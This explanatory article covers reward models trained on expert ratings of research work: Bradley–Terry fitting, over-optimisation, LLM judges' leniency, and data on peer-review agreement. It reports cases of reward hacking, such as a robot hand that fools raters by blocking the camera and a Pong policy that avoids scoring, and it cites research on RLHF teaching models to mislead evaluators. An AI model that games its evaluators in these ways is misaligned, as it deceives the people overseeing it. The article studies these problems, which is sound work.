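# Reward models trained on expert judgement, and what happens when AI systems are optimised for reviewers' approval

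## What a reward model of expert judgement is and why one is built

A reward model is an AI model that predicts how people would rate a piece of work. Developers use its predictions as the score when they train a second AI model, which then gets better at producing work that people rate highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became a standard step in making language models, the systems behind chatbots. Contractors or users can rate everyday chatbot answers, but experts must rate scientific hypotheses and experiment plans, and experts are few and busy. A reward model of expert judgement lets developers do a very large amount of training with a small number of expert ratings.

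An AI system might take a researcher's proposal and write a thousand-word plan for the best first experiment to run. No test can show whether the plan is good. Somebody could run the experiment, but that may take months, and a good plan can still produce no findings. A few experts could read and grade the plans, at perhaps ten a day each.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, built almost exactly this. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from the AI company Anthropic, write first-experiment plans for about 300 research proposals, and kept about 60 more proposals for testing. The "expert" was a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, standing in for a human. This is a real simplification, but it let them collect as many expert grades as they wanted, which no panel of humans could supply.

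Training by reward requires a great many grades. The system writes several plans for the same proposal, and each plan gets a score. A training algorithm then adjusts the system's parameters to make plans like the high-scoring ones slightly more likely and plans like the low-scoring ones slightly less likely. The cycle then repeats with new plans. Each round changes little, because a score is a single number for a thousand words of text and doesn't show which sentences earned it. Old grades also become less useful, because after enough rounds the system writes plans unlike the ones the experts read. When Ye and Benton trained directly on the expert's scores, they used on the order of 100,000 graded plans to reach their best result. Five human experts grading ten plans a day each would need 2,000 working days, or about eight years, to grade that many.

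A reward model makes up the shortfall. The experts grade as many plans as they can, and developers train a model on those grades until it outputs roughly the grade an expert would give a new plan. The model then does the scoring. Ye and Benton retrained a reward model at intervals on new expert feedback and matched the result of training directly on expert grades, using about a tenth as many of those grades. For the five imaginary experts, that reduces eight years of work to 200 working days, which is still a lot of reading but an amount a laboratory could pay for.

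### Policy, proxy, gold and distance

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy*. The *proxy reward* is the score that training increases, which here is the reward model's prediction. The *gold reward* is the better but more expensive judgement that the proxy stands in for.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures what happens when a policy trains for a long time against an imperfect reward model. Human labels on the scale needed cost too much, so the paper uses a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human raters. Smaller reward models trained on its labels serve as the proxies. The paper calls the large model's output the "gold" reward, which can mislead, because the experiment doesn't test whether the rater's judgements are correct.

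*Over-optimisation* is the stage of training at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) reported an early case in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained summary-writing policies to varying degrees against one reward model and asked people to compare the results with summaries written by humans. Light training improved the summaries, but harder training made them worse. Under the heaviest training, the summaries that the reward model scored higher tended to be the ones people liked less. This is probably because the reward model was trained on only a narrow range of rated examples. Training a policy favours whatever scores well, including outputs far outside that range, where the reward model's predictions are little better than guesses. Gao and colleagues later fitted curves to the rise and fall of the gold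 reward.

That makes it useful to know how much the policy has changed, and the usual measure is *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler). To calculate it, we sample many outputs from the trained policy. For each output, we divide its probability under the trained policy by its probability under the model the policy started as, and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed. With natural logarithms, a value of 7 means that the trained policy's outputs are typically about a thousand times more probable under it than under the starting model.

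Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty based on this ratio from the reward, partly to keep the policy's summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tie the amount of divergence worth allowing to the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model. The divergence measures only how far the policy has moved from its starting point, so it can't show whether the policy has improved.

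### Truth, expert judgement and predicted judgement

People who talk about the "quality" of an experiment plan may mean any of the following:

- whether the plan is in fact good, so that carrying it out would answer the question;
- what an expert concludes after reading it;
- what the reward model predicts an expert would conclude.

Training uses only the reward model's prediction of the expert's judgement. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three levels of reward. The oracle reward is what developers truly want, such as a correct answer. The human reward is the rating they can collect in practice, typically from one person short of time. The proxy human reward is a cheap automatic imitation of that rating. Wen and colleagues add that the oracle reward usually comes from experts working without a time limit. In fields without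 clear right answers, the closest available approximation to the truth is often a slower, more careful judgement.

The distance from prediction to truth therefore has two parts. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define a single "proxy gap", the true value of an output minus its proxy reward. Write T for the true value, E for the expert's rating and P for the prediction, and the gap splits:

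T − P = (T − E) + (E − P)

E − P is the *prediction gap*, the reward model's error about the expert. T − E is the *judgement gap*, the expert's error about the work. Suppose a plan deserves 4 out of 10 (T), experts give it 7 (E), and the reward model predicts 8 (P). The predicted score is 4 points too high, but a developer who checks the reward model against the experts will find an error of only 1 point and may be satisfied with it.

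Two old experiments show the gaps separately. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a policy to play the video game Pong using a reward model that had learned only from comparisons made early in training. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept up the same rally endlessly. The comparisons came from the game's own score, so they contained no mistakes. The reward model had learned only part of what the score measured, so the failure was purely a prediction gap.

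The other case is a robot hand. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) takes the example from earlier work by Krakovna and others. Human raters watched flat images of the hand and rewarded it for grasping an object. The policy learned to move the hand between the viewer and the object, which looks like a grasp in a flat image. A reward model that predicted these raters perfectly would also have rewarded this movement.

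The two gaps therefore need different remedies. Developers can shrink the prediction gap by collecting more expert ratings, using a larger reward model, and having experts rate the policy's current outputs rather than older ones. These steps don't reduce the judgement gap. If experts overrate plans written in confident prose, a reward model trained on ten times as many of their ratings will overrate such plans more consistently. To narrow the judgement gap, developers have to change what the experts can see, how much time they have or what tools they can check with, or compare the ratings with later outcomes.

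Part of the judgement gap may be impossible to close. Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better practice could fix, and fundamental ones, which call for a different method or extra safeguards. The robot hand is a tractable case, because a second camera would probably have exposed it. The fundamental problems include people's poor judgement of very difficult work, even with full information and plenty of time, and the danger that a policy will exploit "the difference between what is good and what is evaluated positively". Even a perfect reward model would not prevent that exploitation, because it would predict expert approval and the policy would still be trained to win it.

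### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Developers don't need a reward model of expert judgement when a task has a reliable test that is easy to run. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A *crisp* task has clear criteria: anyone can verify success, and experts agree on the right answer. The clearest example is a mathematical proof in a formal language, which a computer program checks step by step. The program gives the same result every time and takes little compute, so developers can train directly on its results, even a hundred thousand times.

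Wang and colleagues point out that checking only the final answer to a problem gives a lucky guess the same reward as sound reasoning.

A *fuzzy* task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a photograph a photograph of a bus, yet people recognise one at once, and the judgement gap is close to zero. Bowkis and colleagues use the term *hard-to-supervise fuzzy task* only for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their example is research on the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled through. Physicists widely accepted the aether without good evidence, and a poll of the leading experts of 1880 would have rated research on it highly.

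Ye and Benton deliberately study the case in which experts can still grade experiment plans well but cannot grade enough of them. If that assumption holds, the prediction gap is the only problem, and a well-maintained reward model solves much of it. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that it holds for important parts of AI safety research. Much of the disagreement over these methods is about whether expert judgement in a given field is only scarce, or also wrong in a consistent direction.

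### From backflips to research ideas

The method began with simulated robots and non-expert raters. Researchers had tried learning from human ratings for years, on small problems. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, made it work with modern neural networks. They noted that using human feedback directly as the reward is "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so they showed a person pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, asked which was better, and fitted a reward model to the answers. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 such comparisons, collected in under an hour, without anyone having to write down what a backflip is. Across their experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the systems did.

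Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to language in 2020, training a model to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human examples. In an earlier project, labellers had rated the model's summaries highly, but the researchers thought them fairly poor. The reward model had matched the labellers' preferences well enough, but the labellers were judging something other than what the researchers wanted. Stiennon and colleagues therefore put much of their effort into instructing and monitoring labellers.

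Two years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the recipe to general requests to make InstructGPT. Forty contractors wrote and ranked example answers. The reward model learned from rankings on 33,000 prompts, and the last stage of training used 31,000 prompts that no person had labelled. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the procedure fits a model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and themselves.

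When the task is research, that group has to consist of scientists, and demand for their judgement is growing quickly. By August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude "led" about 26% of the company's own AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, according to 杨's article on a Chinese financial news site, *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*. "Led" means that Claude did most of the work while people gave high-level instructions and supervised. None of the measured work was fully autonomous. OpenAI says its agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

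Some of that work is easy to check, because code runs or fails and a training run either reaches its target or does not. It is harder to check whether a question is worth pursuing, or whether an idea is new or an old one in new words. For these judgements, developers have begun to train reward models on scientists' opinions. *IdeaReward* and *TIGER*, both from November 2026, apply the method to research ideas. *TIGER* (2026) had two PhD researchers rate 2,000 ideas each and built a separate reward model for each researcher to capture individual taste. *IdeaReward* (2026) includes as a baseline a language model prompted to act as a reviewer, with criteria such as novelty and significance adapted from the guidelines of three large machine-learning conferences.

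*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest collection of such ratings so far. Bao and colleagues asked scientists to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from the puzzles in the scientists' own recent preprints, and kept 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists. The reward model they trained on these ratings predicted scientists' preferences better than the existing automatic judges did, which is progress on the prediction gap. They do not claim progress on the judgement gap. They call expert judgement one form of evidence among several, alongside whether other scientists adopt an idea, whether experiments support it, and how much long-term influence it has.

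## Collecting expert ratings and fitting the reward model

Before developers fit a reward model, they have to decide who will do the rating, what the raters will read, and whether to ask for a score, a choice or a written criticism. These decisions matter more than the fitting, which is fairly standard, because a reward model can only learn distinctions that the raters made.

### Who rates

The simplest choice is a single expert whom the developers trust. The reward model then has only one set of standards to learn, but it may also learn that person's quirks. *TIGER* includes a small test of how much these quirks matter. The two PhD researchers rated the same ideas on a five-point scale of like and dislike, and each one's reward model then predicted which of two new ideas that researcher had rated higher. The models were right 77% and 80% of the time. When the team swapped the models, so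 that each predicted the other researcher's ratings, both were still right about 75% of the time. Most of what the models had learned was common to both researchers, though a test with two people can't show how far this holds.

Language models are a much cheaper source of ratings, and *TIGER* used three of them to rate the same ideas. A reward model trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings predicted one researcher's preferences 54% of the time and the other's 46%, where chance is 50%. One trained on the ratings of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra did better, at 67% and 62%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the language models filled in a list of separate scores while the researchers only said how much they liked each idea. But the reward models trained on Haiku's ratings and on those of Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash predicted the preferences of each other's raters about 91% of the time, so language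 models can agree closely with each other and still be a poor guide to what a scientist would think.

A large group of experts can cover many fields without taking much of anyone's time, but its members apply different standards, some harsher than others. Bao and colleagues recruited the researchers who wrote the papers from which the hypotheses came. These researchers know the problem especially well and have reason to care about the answer, but they may favour their own ideas. Developers can also use scores that conference reviewers have already given, which cost nothing to collect.

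### What they rate

Conference reviewers rate whole papers, but a developer may want a reward model that rates ideas. To build a benchmark for ideas from acceptance decisions, *IdeaReward* paired an accepted paper with a rejected one from the same conference and research area, had a language model reduce each to an anonymous summary of its idea, and labelled the accepted paper's idea as the better one. But reviewers may have accepted a paper for its strong results or clear writing. *IdeaReward* checked 200 of its labels, which came from reviews or citation counts, against the choices of people who compared only the ideas. These people agreed with 84.5% of the labels, so by their judgement roughly one label in six was wrong.

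Asking experts about the idea itself avoids this problem. It also provides the kind of judgement a research assistant needs, one made before anyone has spent months on the work. But the expert has less information and has to guess how the work would turn out.

Some developers score separate aspects of a text instead of rating a whole idea. Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation*, score aspects such as whether a sentence citing a paper is consistent with that paper. Answers to such narrow questions depend less on taste. But the developer then has to decide how to combine the scores, and a text can score well on every aspect and still be pointless.

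### Scores, choices and written criticism

People often find it easier to say which of two ideas is better than to score a single idea. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), which trains a judge on citation counts, uses comparisons because no universal standard exists for scoring a single idea. Comparisons also remove the difference between harsh and lenient raters, since someone who never gives more than 5 out of 9 still prefers some ideas to others.

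A choice between two ideas doesn't show how much better the winner is, or whether either is any good, since one of two useless experiment plans still wins. Şahinuç and colleagues object that most reward models learn from pairs and so can't assess a text on its own against explicit criteria. They train their reward model to reason through a rubric, a written list of criteria with a description of each score, and then output a score. Because the rubric is part of the input, developers can change the criteria without training a new model.

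Scores contain more information than choices, and developers can turn scores into choices but not the reverse. Five scored hypotheses, for example, give up to ten ranked pairs. Many projects therefore collect scores and train on the pairs, as Bao and colleagues did. *TIGER* used both, with one part of the training loss for the order of the ideas and another for their scores.

Written criticism can show what is wrong with a piece of work, which a score cannot, but it takes experts the most time. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* gives expert effort as a reason to train on ratings, since experts find it far more demanding to write exemplary reasoning than to judge whether an argument is good.

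### Turning choices into a reward

The usual way to fit a reward model to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed in the 1950s for ranking things by paired comparisons. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength, here the reward r, and that only the difference in strength affects who wins. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

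The probability is 50% if the two rewards are equal, 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2.

To build the reward model, developers typically take a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. They run it on both items of a pair to get r_A and r_B. If the rater chose A, the loss for that pair is

loss = −log P(A preferred to B)

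The loss is small when the model gives A the higher reward and large when it gives B the higher reward. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over all the pairs. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, applied to differences in reward.

Suppose a scientist gives hypothesis A a 7 for novelty and hypothesis B a 4, and the half-trained model gives them rewards of 1.2 and 0.4. The difference of 0.8 gives a predicted probability of 69% that the scientist prefers A, so the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If the rewards were swapped, the predicted probability would be 31% and the loss 1.17.

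This calculation would be the same if the scientist had given A a 5 and B a 4. Yet a gap of three points is better evidence than a gap of one, which might have gone the other way on another day. Bao and colleagues therefore subtract a margin proportional to the gap in ratings:

loss = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B − λm)))]

Here m is the gap, 3 in the example, and λ sets how much the gap counts. With λ = 0.1, the margin is 0.3 and the loss rises from 0.37 to 0.47. With λ = 1, the margin is 3 and the loss is 2.31. To bring it back down to 0.37, the model would have to separate the two rewards by 3.8. The margin pushes the model to put clearly different hypotheses far apart and lets it leave similar ones close together. The best λ was 1 for biology and social science, 0.1 for chemistry, and 0 for medicine, where the margin didn't help. *IdeaReward* used the plain loss.

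Rewards fitted with the Bradley–Terry model have two limitations. First, they have no fixed zero. Adding 10 to every reward leaves the differences between them, and therefore the predicted probabilities, unchanged, so a reward of 3.2 doesn't mean that a plan is good. This does little harm when a training algorithm compares several plans for the same proposal, but it is a serious problem if a developer wants to know whether the best plan is worth running. Second, the rewards don't distinguish disagreement from indifference. If half the raters strongly prefer plan A and half strongly prefer plan B, the best fit gives both plans the same reward, just as it would if no rater could tell them apart.

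### Five thousand scientists and their own papers

Bao and colleagues began with 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before journal review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted each paper's central puzzle, the background facts and the authors' own hypotheses. The team discarded any puzzle or background that came too close to restating those hypotheses. Then 26 language models proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone, and each author received five clearly different ones.

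The authors rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability, and how willing they would be to pursue it in a future paper. Novelty meant how much the hypothesis added to the material the models had received, feasibility meant whether someone could design a concrete experiment to test it, and probability meant how likely it was, before any test, to be true. Authors first had to pass a short test on these terms, and the team removed careless answers, such as identical ratings given in under two minutes. Authors took 15 minutes on average.

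Of 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 took part, or about 6%. Those who replied resembled those who didn't in age, publications, citations and earlier work with AI, but none of these measures a person's attitude to AI. All the raters also knew that AI had written the hypotheses, and Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the raters' view of a hypothesis from their reaction to its source.

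To train the reward model, the team compared hypotheses only when the same scientist had rated both. They used four of the ten possible pairs from each scientist, reasoning that the other six could be worked out from those four. A model trained on all ten got about 90% of its training pairs right but fewer than 60% of new ones, which is a sign of memorising. They built the reward model on Qwen3-14B, an open language model with 14 billion parameters, to output separate rewards for novelty, feasibility and probability. A 32-billion-parameter version was no better.

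The results below are pairwise accuracies, the share of pairs in which the model gives a higher score to the hypothesis the scientist preferred. In each cell, the first figure is for a model trained on that field alone and the second for one trained on all four fields.

| Field | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 69% / 63% | 62% / 57% | 67% / 64% |
| Social science | 64% / 63% | 62% / 62% | 67% / 64% |
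| Medicine | 67% / 62% | 60% / 66% | 66% / 68% |
| Chemistry | 60% / 63% | 48% / 59% | 62% / 68% |

In biology and social science, each field's own model reached 62% to 69% and matched or beat the general one. Chemistry supplied only 3% of the preprints, and its own model was worse than chance at predicting feasibility ratings. A developer with few ratings in a field is probably better off using ratings from other fields too, at least until it has more.

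At 65% accuracy, the model gets about one pair in three wrong. Independent conference reviewers agree on which of two papers is better only about 61% of the time, so this is less bad than it sounds. The available alternatives are much less accurate. Bao and colleagues tested three top-ranked models from RewardBench, a public ranking of reward models, and they scored between 47% and 55%. Such models learn mostly from preferences about general chatbot answers, and this training seems to be almost no help in judging hypotheses. *IdeaReward* reports a similar result for eight general reward models, which scored 48% to 52% on pairs taken from peer reviews.

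The *IdeaReward* team's reward model agreed with experts on 68% of those pairs, compared with 63% for the best of the other systems. On pairs of one human-written and one AI-written idea, it agreed with experts 98% to 100% of the time, which is suspiciously high. The training data included pairs of human and AI ideas that a program had put together and labelled, so the model may have learned to recognise AI writing.

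### Judges that approve of nearly everything

A developer could skip the fitting and ask a large language model (LLM) for ratings directly. A model used this way is called an LLM judge. Bao and colleagues gave three LLM judges the same instructions and rating scale as the scientists. No judge's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

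The main problem was that the judges rated almost every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale. They hardly ever gave the very low marks that scientists gave weak hypotheses. Telling the judges to use extreme scores barely helped, increasing the standard deviation (a measure of spread) by only a third of a point on the nine-point scale. When the team turned these ratings into choices between two hypotheses, the judges agreed with the scientists between 30% and 55% of the time, depending on the judge and the question. Ties probably explain most of the lowest figures, because a judge that gives both hypotheses a 7 has not picked the one the scientists preferred.

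The judges' accuracy rose to between 53% and 61% when the team asked them to compare two hypotheses directly. But the hypothesis they favoured changed when the team swapped the order or asked which was worse instead of which was better, so their choices reflected little real preference.

The judges also favoured AI-written work. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave AI hypotheses an average of 6.67 for novelty and the authors' own hypotheses 4.36. DeepSeek R1's averages were 7.30 and 6.20. The authors didn't rate their own hypotheses for novelty, so the survey can't show that the judges had the order wrong, but nothing in the scientists' ratings supports that order. All three judges date from 2025, and newer ones have not obviously solved the problem. In *IdeaReward*, GPT-5.5 picked the better-reviewed idea 58% of the time.

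### What the scientists preferred

The scientists had biases too. They rated hypotheses that resembled their own as more feasible and more likely to be true, though less novel. They were also more willing to pursue these hypotheses than others they had given the same ratings.

Bao and colleagues estimated how much each rating contributed to a scientist's willingness to pursue a hypothesis. Each extra point for probability went with 0.31 extra points of willingness, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Scientists mostly wanted to work on hypotheses they thought were likely to be true. This preference was strongest in biology and medicine, where failed experiments can be very expensive. It is sensible for scientists who have to justify a grant, but a research assistant trained to satisfy it would tend to propose safe extensions of what people already believe.

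Senior scientists were less willing than junior ones to pursue the AI's hypotheses, though they seem to have thought them about as good. The average difference between the least and most cited scientists in a field was only 0.16 points, but in social science it was about half a point. Seniority made no significant difference to the ratings for novelty, feasibility or probability.

Which of these biases the reward model learns depends on the question developers train it on. Bao and colleagues trained theirs on novelty, feasibility and probability, so it should have learned little of the senior scientists' reluctance, which it would have learned if they had trained it on willingness to pursue.

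The preference for familiar ideas is harder to keep out, because it affects the feasibility and probability ratings themselves. The reward model also receives the scientist's own hypotheses as input, to represent that scientist's point of view, so it could learn to reward hypotheses that resemble them. This may be partly justified, since the scientist has studied the problem and a hypothesis close to theirs may be more likely to be true. The ratings alone can't show how much of the preference comes from knowledge rather than vanity.

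### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

The survey collected a few minutes of judgement from each of thousands of people. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), who are researchers in AI safety and decision theory, instead used a handful of raters who spent far longer on each item. Their paper, *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, deals with what they call conceptual questions, such as whether people have free will or which moral theory is best. Nobody has access to the answers, and there is no accepted method for finding them, but people can make progress by arguing. Many strategic questions in AI safety are of this kind.

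Cooper and colleagues have experts rate critiques of a given position, because ratings of answers to such questions would mostly record which side each expert is on. They point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet people on both sides often agree that a particular argument is important. An argument is even easier to judge when the rater has the text of the position it attacks and can see which concessions that text already includes.

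One position in the dataset is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection fails because the premise is only about what somebody believes. Three raters gave it 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4, a leading model at the time, gave it 0.9. According to another critique, the hidden "ought" is in the second premise, since if all her beliefs are true, people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The three raters gave this one 0.95, 1 and 1. They could agree on both critiques without agreeing on whether anyone can derive an "ought" from an "is".

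Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven criteria:

- centrality: how much the position depends on the point under attack;
- strength: how well the attack succeeds;
- correctness: how far the critique's claims are true;
- clarity: how unambiguous it is after careful reading;
- dead weight: how much of it is irrelevant;
- single issue: whether it sticks to one objection;
- overall quality.

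Raters often can't tell whether a critique makes a strong objection on a side issue or a weak one on the main issue, so the researchers multiply strength by centrality before comparing ratings.

A short position and critique take 5 to 15 minutes to rate. The 2025 version of the dataset contained 951 critiques, about half of them written by language models. Emery Cooper rated 946 of them, so a reward model trained on the dataset learns mainly one person's judgement. Three colleagues each rated more than a hundred of the same critiques without seeing Cooper's scores. The table compares their ratings, and those of GPT-5, the best language model of the time, with Cooper's first ratings. It shows the average distance from Cooper's ratings, where 0 is a perfect match.

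| Second rater | Critiques in common | Rater's distance | GPT-5's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

The colleagues' ratings were clearly closer to Cooper's than GPT-5's were, but they still differed from hers. To find out why, the group spent seven to eight hours discussing 52 critiques. Four members had rated all of them, and two others had rated some. Members could change a rating only for a reason about the argument itself, not because others disagreed. Most large disagreements came from reading the position or the critique differently, or from different views on how much detail a refutation needs. Only three large disagreements remained after the discussion.

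Cooper also rechecked most of her ratings on these critiques before the discussion. Her first ratings were 0.123 away from the group's final average, and her rechecked ones 0.077. She could see LLM judges' ratings while rechecking but felt that they added little, so most of the gain probably came from rereading the critiques. Rechecking is an easy way to improve the data when a project can afford only one expert. The discussion is weaker evidence of accuracy, because the raters are colleagues who share many interests. Cooper and colleagues grant that other raters might have produced different results.

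By August 2026 the dataset, now called LMCA, had grown to 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines it with two other tests to rank language models. LMCA makes up 60% of the index. A test of whether a model's stated beliefs are logically consistent and a set of multiple-choice questions in decision theory make up 20% each. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are somewhat noisy, Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would score only about 85. They put the ceiling for the whole index at about 91. The best model in August, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6.

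### A judge trained on the critiques

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports the results of training Qwen 3.6-27B, an open language model, on these ratings. The researchers asked the model for a single digit from 0 to 9. The model assigns a probability to each digit, and the researchers used the average of the digits, weighted by probability, as its rating.

The loss pulls the reward model's probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, so it penalises large errors much more than small ones. If the loss had compared only the model's average prediction with the rating, the model could have matched a middling rating by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, this one uses the ratings directly, so a high score means that the critique is good by the rubric's standards, and not merely better than some other critique.

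The researchers split the dataset into training and test sets in five different ways. They scored each judge by its ranking error, which counts how often it puts two critiques of the same position in the wrong order and gives more weight to pairs that the expert rated far apart. The trained judge had a lower error than the untrained model on every split, and on average it closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model. On one split, training reduced the error from 0.111 to 0.076. Training four times as long on that split reduced it to 0.053, with only 262 critiques in the training set.

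A few hundred ratings could hardly teach a model to reason about philosophy. The researchers conclude that the model largely had the ability already and that training brought it out. It probably also helped that the ratings were careful and came mostly from one person, whereas Bao and colleagues had to fit the tastes of thousands of people.

Most of the improvement came from scoring bad critiques more accurately. One test set contained 58 critiques written by a language model and rated 0.1 or lower by the expert. Before training, the judge gave 29% of them a score of 0.9 or more, and did the same for 10% of the equally bad critiques written by people. After training, it gave none of the critiques in either group such a high score. A judge that no longer gives high scores to fluent but bad critiques is useful, particularly as a reward, because a policy trained against it will produce a lot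 of fluent text. But the result is weaker evidence about whether the judge can tell a good critique from a very good one.

It also doesn't show how the judge identifies the bad critiques. In this dataset, critiques written by language models are mostly weak, and long ones written by the researchers themselves are almost always strong. A judge could therefore do well by recognising who wrote a critique and ignoring its content. To test for this, the researchers had the judge rate reworded versions of the critiques. Its ratings hardly changed, and it kept its advantage over the untrained model. Results were more mixed on Mandarin translations, where the trained judge did worse than the untrained model on two of the five splits. The researchers suspect they stopped training too early. On another split, where the judge already beat the untrained model in Mandarin, longer training cut its Mandarin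 error from 0.084 to 0.055.

The rewording test rules out the idea that the judge had memorised particular phrases, but it doesn't rule out every shortcut. A reworded critique may keep its length, structure and kind of objection, and any of these could reveal its author. The researchers accept that some superficial cues may survive rewording. They had not yet trained a policy against the judge. When someone does, they expect a major challenge to be reward hacking, in which the policy exploits the judge's weaknesses instead of reasoning better.

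## Measuring how far reviewers agree, and what agreement proves

The reward model that Bao and colleagues trained picks the hypothesis a scientist prefers about two times in three. Whether that is good depends on how often a second scientist would pick the same one. Missing a third of the choices is poor if experts nearly always agree. But if they often disagree, no model can do much better, because each choice depends partly on who is choosing and on what day.

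Developers compare reward models with inter-reviewer agreement, which is how often two independent reviewers of the same work reach the same verdict or ranking. Most of the evidence on this agreement comes from machine-learning conferences, where several people score each paper separately and many of the scores are public.

### Two committees for the same papers

The conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in machine learning, has twice had two committees judge the same papers. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the 2014 experiment, which they ran as programme chairs. They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random, divided the reviewers into two committees, and had each committee judge the chosen papers independently. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted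 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 25.9%.

The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. They duplicated a tenth of the submissions and sent the two copies of each paper to separate committees. Each committee had its own reviewers and an area chair, who oversees a paper's reviews and recommends a decision. The committees didn't know about the experiment. Of the 882 duplicated papers still under review when the first reviews came out, the two committees reached different decisions on 203, or 23.0%.

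People usually quote a more alarming result, that about half the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its reviewing again. This is the same finding, expressed as a share of acceptances instead of all papers. In 2021 one committee accepted 206 papers and the other accepted 195, with 99 in common. The 203 split decisions are 23.0% of the 882 papers, but 50.6% of the 401 acceptances. Committees reject most papers and often agree on which ones, so split decisions make up a much larger share of acceptances than of submissions.

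If each committee accepts a share *a* of the papers and they split on a share D, the share of the accepted list that changes is

D / 2a = 0.230 / (2 × 0.227) = 0.51

Two committees that accepted papers at random would also agree on many rejections. They would disagree on 2a(1 − a) of the papers, where a is the acceptance rate. At the 2021 rate, that is 35.1% of papers, and 77% of the accepted list would change from one committee to the other. By either measure, the real committees did about 35% better than chance. In 2014, random committees would have disagreed on 37.5% of papers, and the real ones did 31% better. The decisions contained information about the papers, though much less than authors might hope.

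Some of the disagreement was mild. The area chairs had marked which decisions could easily have gone the other way, and if we don't count those cases as disagreements, the 2021 committees disagreed on only 16% of papers. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, an earlier summary, also reports a survey of the people who had overseen the split papers. In 48% of the answers, the respondent called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In only 7% did the respondent say the other committee was right. But in some cases one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed, so its verdict was better informed.

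The 23% figure could be a little too high, because some authors put more effort into answering the reviews of whichever copy had the better scores, which would have pushed the two verdicts apart. It could also be a little too low, because it counts as agreements 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764, or 26.6%.

The committees agreed least on which papers deserved the conference's highest honours, talks and "spotlights". One chose 29 papers and the other 25, with only 3 in common, which is just 8% better than chance. This choice may be more subjective than the decision to accept, because it depends partly on which papers will interest a broad audience. The result should still worry developers, because they want a reward model to recognise the best work as well as reject the worst.

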